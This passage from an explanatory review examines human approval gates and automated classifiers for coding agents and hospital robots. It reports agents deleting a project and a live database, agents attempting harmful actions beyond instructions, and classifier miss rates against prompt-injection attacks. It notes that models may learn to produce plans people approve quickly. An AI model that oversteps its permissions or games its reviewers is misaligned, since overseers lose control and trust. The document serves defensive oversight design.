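Repeated requests help to explain the 80 cases of automatic approval, even though no request appeared in those cases for users to read carelessly. Zhong and colleagues write that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. The researchers connect this to decision fatigue in psychology and approval fatigue in computer security. One user turned off a protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted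 90% of the project. Hospital staff could make the same mistake with a robot. If they grew tired of approving its lift journeys and permitted all of them, they would see no request before a journey that took medicine to the wrong floor.

The 31 uninformative requests are a different failure, because reading them carefully would not have helped. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but that file can contain any instructions. A robot's request to "run cleaning routine 4" would be as uninformative if the operator couldn't find out which surfaces the routine covers and what liquid it uses.

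These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. People write a public report when something goes wrong, so a user who rejected a harmful command in time probably didn't write one. The collection also doesn't include the number of sessions that ran under automatic approval without trouble. The 80 cases do show that counting only the requests people answer can make a gate look more reliable than it is, since its most tired users may have stopped receiving requests.

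### Reminders in busy clinics

After 50 harmless requests in a long coding session, a tester has been working for a long time, has read many similar messages and has learned to expect nothing dangerous. Studies in other fields separate these possible causes of less careful review a little better.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and about 326,000 warnings about drug allergies or interactions. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and acted on 19% of them.

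Having more patients or more visits per year made no measurable difference to how likely clinicians were to act on a reminder. However, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which would turn 19% into about 13%. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was separately associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

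When a reminder returned, clinicians who had dismissed it the first time dismissed it again 87.9% of the time, while those who had accepted it dismissed it 51.9% of the time. There may be a good reason to dismiss a reminder again, such as a patient who still doesn't want the vaccine. But if a robot asks about the same notice at every turn, the operator's first answer will probably determine the later ones, even if the situation has changed.

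Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. If habituation caused the problem, a new reminder should have worked best in its first months and then lost its effect. Of the six new reminders they followed among 46 clinicians, only one, for flu vaccines, showed this pattern, probably because more and more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. However, clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have been habituated to reminders in general before any of the six arrived. An earlier trial that the researchers cite did find a decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial, so the evidence on habituation is mixed.

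Because the study was observational, the 30% figure may partly reflect something other than the reminders themselves. Clinicians who get more reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients, and the analysis could adjust for this only roughly. The researchers also couldn't tell which dismissals were mistakes. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings overall, which left little room for acceptance to fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of these warnings and physicians 0.2%, so the same system may get quite different responses from different staff.

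Some other evidence suggests that volume matters. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-assessment and compared the nurses at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

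The timing of requests may matter as much as their number. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. A nurse who supervises a robot while caring for patients would receive most of its requests while doing another task.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

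A person can also read a request at the right moment but not understand what the machine will do. Aviation researchers studied this problem in "management by consent", where the computer acts only if the person approves. This corresponds to level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a different conflict for the pilots to detect. Olson and Sarter had distinguished the main kinds of conflict in an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when a pilot is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation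 does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. A pilot who checks the new runway will find it correct and may have no reason to look at the altitudes.

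Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Both are information problems that would remain even if the pilots had received only one request all day. The hospital operator could make a similar error by checking that the destination is Station 103, as a colleague said on the phone, but overlooking that the new plan also leaves out the 14:30 deadline.

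With the timeouts described earlier, a robot might return to its original task at 14:18 unless somebody answers. This gives the operator a deadline, and time pressure appears to make people worse at finding conflicts. This is another reason for the default to be an action the operator has already authorised, because an operator without time to check can then safely leave the request unanswered.

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), also found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. People check less when they trust whoever gave the instruction, so an operator may likewise approve a change without checking carefully if it seems to come from the hospital's management. The effect of low trust in the automation is more surprising, because one might expect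 a pilot who distrusts it to watch it more closely.

The pilots were professionals in their own type of aircraft, so experience with the equipment was evidently not enough. A hospital shouldn't assume that a training course will make its operators notice an unexpected side effect that the request doesn't mention.

### Harm that almost never appears

Attacks are probably rare in most buildings, so the operator is looking for something that almost never appears. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

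In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty young adults each looked through 1,400 pictures for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. When half of the pictures contained a tool, participants without the key missed 10% of the tools and those with it missed 4%. When only 2% of the pictures contained one, they missed 31% and 10%, respectively.

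The searchers had apparently noticed many of the missed tools but had already pressed the button for "no tool". An operator who immediately regrets approving a request could benefit from a few seconds to withdraw the approval, if the robot hasn't reached its point of commitment. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such slips explain much of what radiologists miss, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while the searchers took less than three. Slips may be fairly common among operators who answer within a few seconds and rarer among those who study the evidence.

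Rarity can also change the decision itself. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises earlier work finding that people who seldom find a target want stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. Both habits save time when nearly every case is harmless. An operator with the same habits would approve a slightly odd request that they would have phoned someone about if attacks were common.

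*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, suggests that people miss rare targets even outside laboratories, where mistakes have serious consequences. Clinicians missed cancers when 1% of cases contained one, but found the same cancers when 50% did. In the 1% condition, they believed they were assessing real patients, so they were probably more motivated there, if anything. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

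Searchers also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-search game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found these 30 in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. This would be a serious problem for a robot's operator, who might become good at correcting a wrong bowl or shelf by doing it every day, yet still miss a hijacked delivery that happens once a year.

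Rarity probably contributed to the low catch rate in Anthropic's study, where each session contained a single dangerous command, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a tester who had answered 50 harmless requests, about 2% of requests were dangerous, the same rate as in Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition. In that condition, people without the correction key still found 69% of the targets, while the testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands. Fleck and Mitroff's participants knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers were trying to finish a programming task and nobody had told them to watch for dangerous commands.

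Hossain and colleagues' experiment with approval screens lies between these two. Their volunteers had no other task, half of the requests were harmful, and the volunteers caught between 45.0% and 75.8% of the harmful ones, depending on the screen. The people, tasks and kinds of harm all differed from Anthropic's, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to rarity. But a hospital that tested its approval screen with half the requests harmful would probably overestimate how well its operators would catch harmful requests that arrive a few times a year.

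### From these reviewers to robot operators

None of the robot experiments described earlier measured how often an operator catches a bad plan. The researchers either used random or scripted replies, assumed correct answers, or didn't test whether users would reject a bad plan.

To measure how often operators catch harmful requests, researchers would have to plant some in their ordinary work without telling them which ones. This is difficult because it takes so many requests. If the true catch rate were about 14%, researchers would need roughly 180 planted requests to estimate it to within five percentage points. Keeping harmful requests as rare as 2% would then require about 9,000 requests in total, or 1,500 hours of supervision at six requests an hour. A higher share of harmful requests would shorten the study but also lead operators to expect them.

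Such a study would also have to include conditions that a coding session lacks. A robot's operator can look through its camera, telephone the nurse at Station 101 or walk down the corridor, and any of these could raise the catch rate well above the testers'. Physical consequences may also make operators more careful, since most people would think harder about a patient's medicine than about a file in a test environment. But the operator may be responsible for several robots and a ward full of patients, and a phone call takes much longer than pressing "approve".

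The harmful requests would need to include some that are obviously wrong, such as pouring away a patient's medicine, and some that are plausible, such as the change to Station 103. An average over both could be misleading, because operators might catch nearly all of the obvious requests and almost none of the plausible ones, which are the kind an attacker would choose.

### How many harmful actions the gate would stop

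As before, multiplying trigger recall by catch rate gives the share of harmful actions stopped. With a recall of 95% and the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study, it is

0.95 × 0.136 = 12.9%

Of 100 harmful actions, 5 would run without a confirmation request, about 82 would run after the operator approved them, and the operator would stop the other 13. These numbers assume that the software figure carries over to robots, which is not a safe assumption, so the calculation is more useful for comparing different catch rates.

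| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Harmful actions stopped at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Coding testers after 50 or more requests | 5% |
| 13.6% | All coding testers | 13% |
| 17% | Coding testers early in a session | 16% |
| 45.0% | Volunteers with a short description | 43% |
| 75.8% | Volunteers with the best approval screen | 72% |

At the testers' catch rate, even a perfect trigger would raise the share stopped only from 12.9% to 13.6%. Improving the trigger from 95% to 99% would add about half a percentage point, but the share would fall by more than that if the extra false alarms made the operator slightly less attentive.

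Multiplying the two rates assumes that operators are equally good at catching flagged and unflagged harm. Anthropic's counts can be used to check this for software. If the classifier had served only as a trigger and the testers had made the same decisions, 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.0%) would have been both flagged and rejected, almost the same percentage as in the example. But testers who received only the flagged commands would have seen far fewer requests and might have read them more carefully.

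A persistent attack can make the result worse. If a false notice leads the planner to propose the same harmful action again after a rejection, and the gate hasn't stored the operator's answer, the operator has to reject it every time. With a catch rate of 13.6% and independent decisions, the chance of rejecting it twice in a row is 1.8%. The real chance should be higher, because people will probably recognise a request they have just rejected, but the attacker still gets a second attempt without extra effort.

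Such a low catch rate would also change the choice between acting, asking and refusing. Take the penalties from Derner's loss matrix and an instruction that is either clear or unsafe, with probability p of being unsafe. If the operator catches a share c of unsafe instructions, a question costs 1, and confirming an unsafe instruction costs another 20, the expected losses are

Execute: 20p

Ask: 1 + 20(1 − c)p

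Refuse: 4(1 − p)

With c at 95%, these give the earlier thresholds of about 5% and 60%, and asking is the best choice when p is between them. With c at 13.6%, asking is never the best choice, so the robot should execute the instruction if p is below about 17% and refuse it otherwise. Under these penalties, asking is only ever worthwhile if the operator catches more than 30% of unsafe instructions. A hospital that wouldn't let its robot act on an instruction with a 15% chance of being unsafe would need a higher penalty for unsafe execution, which would make the robot refuse more often. Questions would still be useful for ambiguous instructions, where the operator only has to supply a missing detail.

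## Reducing requests while keeping review effective

Asking an operator about a possibly unsafe instruction was never the best choice at the coding testers' catch rate. A hospital can try to raise that rate by sending its operators fewer requests, and it can check whether they examine the ones they receive. Researchers have measured some of these remedies in software agents, but others are only proposals, and the evidence on robot operators is as weak as it was for catch rates.

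### Forbidding, allowing and asking

A robot can use fixed rules to decide on many actions without asking a person. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The order matters when the lists overlap. If a hospital allows driving in all corridors but forbids the one outside the isolation ward, the robot stays out of that corridor only if the gate applies the prohibition first.

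Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale for AI agents in banks, with twelve classes from reading data to creating further agents. Reading carries the least risk on this scale, but that ranking doesn't transfer well to robots, because a robot may have to take a camera into a patient's room to read something.

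Sorting actions into a few broad classes sends many harmless ones to a person for review, while a very detailed list is hard to keep up to date. People may also disagree about where an action belongs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model judge 125 coding-agent actions from three reviewer roles. It labelled 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a hospital should probably settle its lists with the ward staff before the robot arrives.

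The clearest measured reduction in requests comes from letting an agent act freely within a boundary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission requests when it let Claude Code run commands without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. A robot's nearest equivalent to a sandbox is a fenced work area with nothing fragile or dangerous inside. In either case, the approach is safe only if the boundary is drawn correctly.

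### One approval for a whole plan

The signed mission in AuthGuard-R already serves as a single approval of the package, the destination and the deadline. Without this approval, a 20-action errand with a confirmation rate of 10% would produce two requests on average, probably while the operator was doing something else. Wang and colleagues suggest settling ambiguities before an agent starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. This seems sensible, but they haven't tested it with users.

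People may mistake the plan for a reliable account of what will happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers made this assumption about coding agents. A robot's plan can also leave out details that nobody knows yet, as HAMMR's did when users approved picking up a cube before the camera had located it. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single requests, but that doesn't prove they read plans more closely.

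Software therefore needs to compare each later action with the approved plan and request confirmation again when they differ. Irreversible steps may need separate approval if the plan left out their details. For example, an operator can approve "give the medicine to the patient in bed 4" in the morning, but a different patient may be in that bed by the afternoon.

### Standing permissions that widen

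A standing permission lets the operator answer a question once for all later cases. Wang and colleagues found that this was the most common way agent products reduced requests. Each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and usually nothing later removes the permission.

Many Claude Code users have set it to ask for fewer confirmations. In June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written an allow-rule. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off all requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

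Wang and colleagues call this widening "scope creep". They link it to an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database because its settings gave it access to far more than its task required. Only two of the 21 products they studied had any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. They propose reminding users how much they have allowed in total and making permissions easier to take back.

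A robot's permission to use the lift could cover only certain floors, exclude trips with medicine and expire at the end of the shift. But when permissions expire, staff get some of the requests again. If a ward had 30 permissions that expired every week, staff would have to renew about four a day, and they might start doing so by reflex too.

### Automated review in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human reviewer with software. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and reverse later. Every other action goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks it.

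The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, covering irreversible destruction, sending private data outside, weakening security (for example by turning off logs), relying on code or credentials the user never mentioned, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action itself and not just the goal behind it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project) doesn't authorise deleting the copies on a shared server.

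An automatic check on actions can have two stages. The first quickly gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons about it at more length. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude attempted something harmful that went beyond its instructions. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the complete system missed 17%. With so few cases, the complete system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

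When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty false blocks, so the limit should seldom interrupt ordinary work. But three attempts may be too many when the action is dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three got through. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier will tend to give similar attempts the same result.

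The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How auto mode did against attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the attacks that succeeded and gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks that Anthropic had not received. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

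The 7% miss rate may be slightly too low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the improved one would miss nearly 8%. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

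Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using external material meant to redirect the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without any such safeguard, which left auto mode very little to prevent.

The same tests provide more evidence on automated review from a competing product, OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer on, a reduction of about two thirds. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

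### What a robot would need

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier. This works for code because the command alone often shows what is wrong. For example, sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever the agent has just read.

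A robot's gate could judge a changed destination in the same way, as AuthGuard-R's field checks do. But whether it is safe to pour bottle 2 into beaker 1 depends on their contents, and the robot may have only camera images to identify them. If the reviewer relies on the same images, someone who swaps the labels can mislead both the planner and the reviewer.

Engineers could instead give the reviewer a short list of measured facts, such as the package's barcode, its weight and the robot's position on the map. Each fact would be labeled with its source, and the list would exclude text from the scene. The gate could check the barcode against the pharmacy's records and the weight against the expected weight, and ask a person when either did not match or a necessary fact was missing. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in tasks that used a browser through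 screenshots. This is another reason not to assume that results for text will hold for cameras.

A robot also can't undo a mistake such as breaking a cup, whereas a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file from the project folder. When no user is present, Claude Code ends the program after too many blocked actions, but a robot holding a hot pan must reach its hold state before its program ends.

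If auto mode's error rates did carry over, they would greatly reduce the number of requests. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them hijacked, a system that missed 17% of hijacks and flagged 0.4% of harmless actions would send the operator about 48 requests instead of 509. About one in six would concern a hijack, instead of one in fifty. However, only about 8 of the hijacked actions would reach the operator, instead of 9 or 10.

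### Planted requests and review records

A hospital can check whether its operators still read requests by planting some that they ought to reject. Hsu and colleagues recommend this for banks, using software that would occasionally insert a harmless but clearly wrong proposal, record the answer and prevent the action from running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends replaying near misses, partly because this may help people stay engaged and keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or more training.

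Planted tests did not improve anyone's reviewing in any of the three reports that used them. They should at least expose very careless reviewing quickly. An operator who catches 80% of harmful requests has less than a 1% chance of missing three planted ones in a row, while one with the coding testers' catch rate has a 65% chance. But an operator who knows about the tests may mistake a real attack for a test and reject it without telling anyone.

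Hsu and colleagues would also classify a system as one where people approve every important action only if its logs show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, they would classify it as a system that works on its own and asks for help when uncertain. This is a good rule for preventing companies from claiming oversight they don't have, although a working draft like theirs can't show how well it works.

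The time between a request and its review can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of the reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A manager who looked only at this delay might conclude that reviewers had become more careful, but the changes may have just waited longer in a queue.

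Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. Their suggested remedies, such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, are untested.

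A robot's software could record how long the request was open, whether the operator looked at the photograph and whether they phoned the station. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such data can end up being used to judge employees, and that people may change how they work to score well. For example, an operator who knows that the hospital tracks how long requests stay open can leave one open without reviewing it.

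### Second approvers and limits on workload

Two approvers catch more than one if they make different mistakes. If each catches a share c of harmful requests independently, and either can stop the robot, together they catch

1 − (1 − c)²

If each approver caught 13.6%, as the coding testers did, two together would catch 25%. If each caught 75.8%, as volunteers did with the best approval screen, two would catch 94%. A second approver therefore adds the most percentage points when the first catches neither very few nor nearly all, and two inattentive approvers are still not a reliable check. The real gain would be smaller if both read the same misleading request, or if each relied on the other to check it.

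Mitchell and colleagues suggest that consequential actions get a second review from someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. AuthGuard-R requires more approvers as the risk rises, so only a few actions need the extra review. The calculation suggests that the second reviewer should also use a separate source of information, for example by phoning Station 101 while the first checks the pharmacy record.

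*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. In the earlier example of a broken lift, a hospital could keep its laundry robots parked so that the operator had time for the ones carrying medicine.

Turan used a simulation to estimate how many requests a gate should send. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

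r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th and only 20% from the 65th on. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of actions, only 42% did. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

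Turan makes clear that this result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because about two thirds of his 125 actions needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than a delivery robot would propose. His gate could only send an action to the reviewer or let it run. A robot that has used up its operator's capacity for review can instead refuse the change and continue with its original task.

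### Which remedies products use

Wang and colleagues examined 59 academic papers and 21 agent products, as of April 2026, to find out how people take part in security decisions. They also looked at 26 security add-ons, and none of this material concerned robots.

| Way of controlling the agent | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools or networks it may use | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while it works | 5 | 15 |
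| Rules written beforehand | 13 | 14 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic comparison with the user's request | 5 | 0 |

The products with approval reduced requests through methods such as standing permissions, sandboxes, approval of whole plans and a single permission for a session. Unlike one academic system, none of them adjusted requests to the estimated risk of each action. In its own tests, that system stopped all targeted attacks while losing 2% of its usefulness. Such a strong laboratory result remains somewhat doubtful until someone repeats it in a product.

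The zero in the last row is hard to reconcile with auto mode, whose classifier compares actions with the user's messages. Wang and colleagues may have classified auto mode differently or overlooked it. Either way, their claim that no product leaves the safety decision to a language model alone no longer describes the default in Claude Code. The zero for data labels covers only labels that users can see or set. A hospital could still use AuthGuard-R's provenance labels, because engineers would set them up and operators wouldn't have to maintain them.

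### Should software replace most approvals?

The argument for replacing human confirmation with a classifier is based on how people behave. The testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, and many users had already stopped receiving requests, so the classifier may not be replacing a careful reviewer in practice. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. They chose to adopt it, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

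Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already check each action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

Wang and colleagues believe people must remain the final authority because some decisions depend on facts that only the user has, which even a better model can't infer from an incomplete instruction. They add that a model checking another model may be vulnerable to the same manipulation. They also argue that all 21 products they studied kept people involved, but this argument is weaker now that one of the best-known products has moved most approvals to software.

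Mitchell and colleagues object that someone who mostly watches a machine gradually loses practice in the work itself, and is then least prepared when the machine fails. The evidence they cite comes from other uses of automation and AI, so how fast a robot operator's skills would decline is unknown. Careless approvals can also damage the model if developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, because the model may learn to produce plans that people approve quickly.

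Mitchell and colleagues want people to have fewer and better decisions to make, along with breaks and regular practice without AI. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a whole sequence of actions that the user has to follow. This distinction is fair, but it isn't an argument for the usual approval requests, which they don't defend.

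Accountability is a weaker reason to keep every confirmation request. When someone approves a request by reflex, the log records their name even though they didn't consider the action. Hsu and colleagues require a named owner for each deployed system, and that person remains responsible whether or not anyone approves each action.

Shared errors are a more serious concern for robots than for code. The coding testers caught hardly any of the commands that the classifier missed, so people who read the same text as the software may add little. But a robot's operator can phone Station 101 or look at the bottle, which no model that depends on the same camera can do. It therefore makes sense for software to review reversible actions within the signed mission, and for people to review changes to the mission and irreversible steps they can check independently.

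### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the human oversight that high-risk AI systems need. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. They can have these abilities without approving every action. A robot that rarely requests confirmation could meet the requirements if its operator understands it and can stop it. Constant requests could encourage the over-reliance that operators must be able to guard against.

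The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were postponed by an amending regulation (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). For Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027, the duties apply only after a substantial modification, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

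Many robots may never come under Article 14 directly. The amendment moved machinery to a different section of Annex I, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this takes it out of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 14 doesn't apply to products in that section. If a delivery robot counts as high-risk only because it is a machine, any duty to provide human oversight will have to come from machinery law. A robot with a use listed in Annex III could still fall under Article 14.
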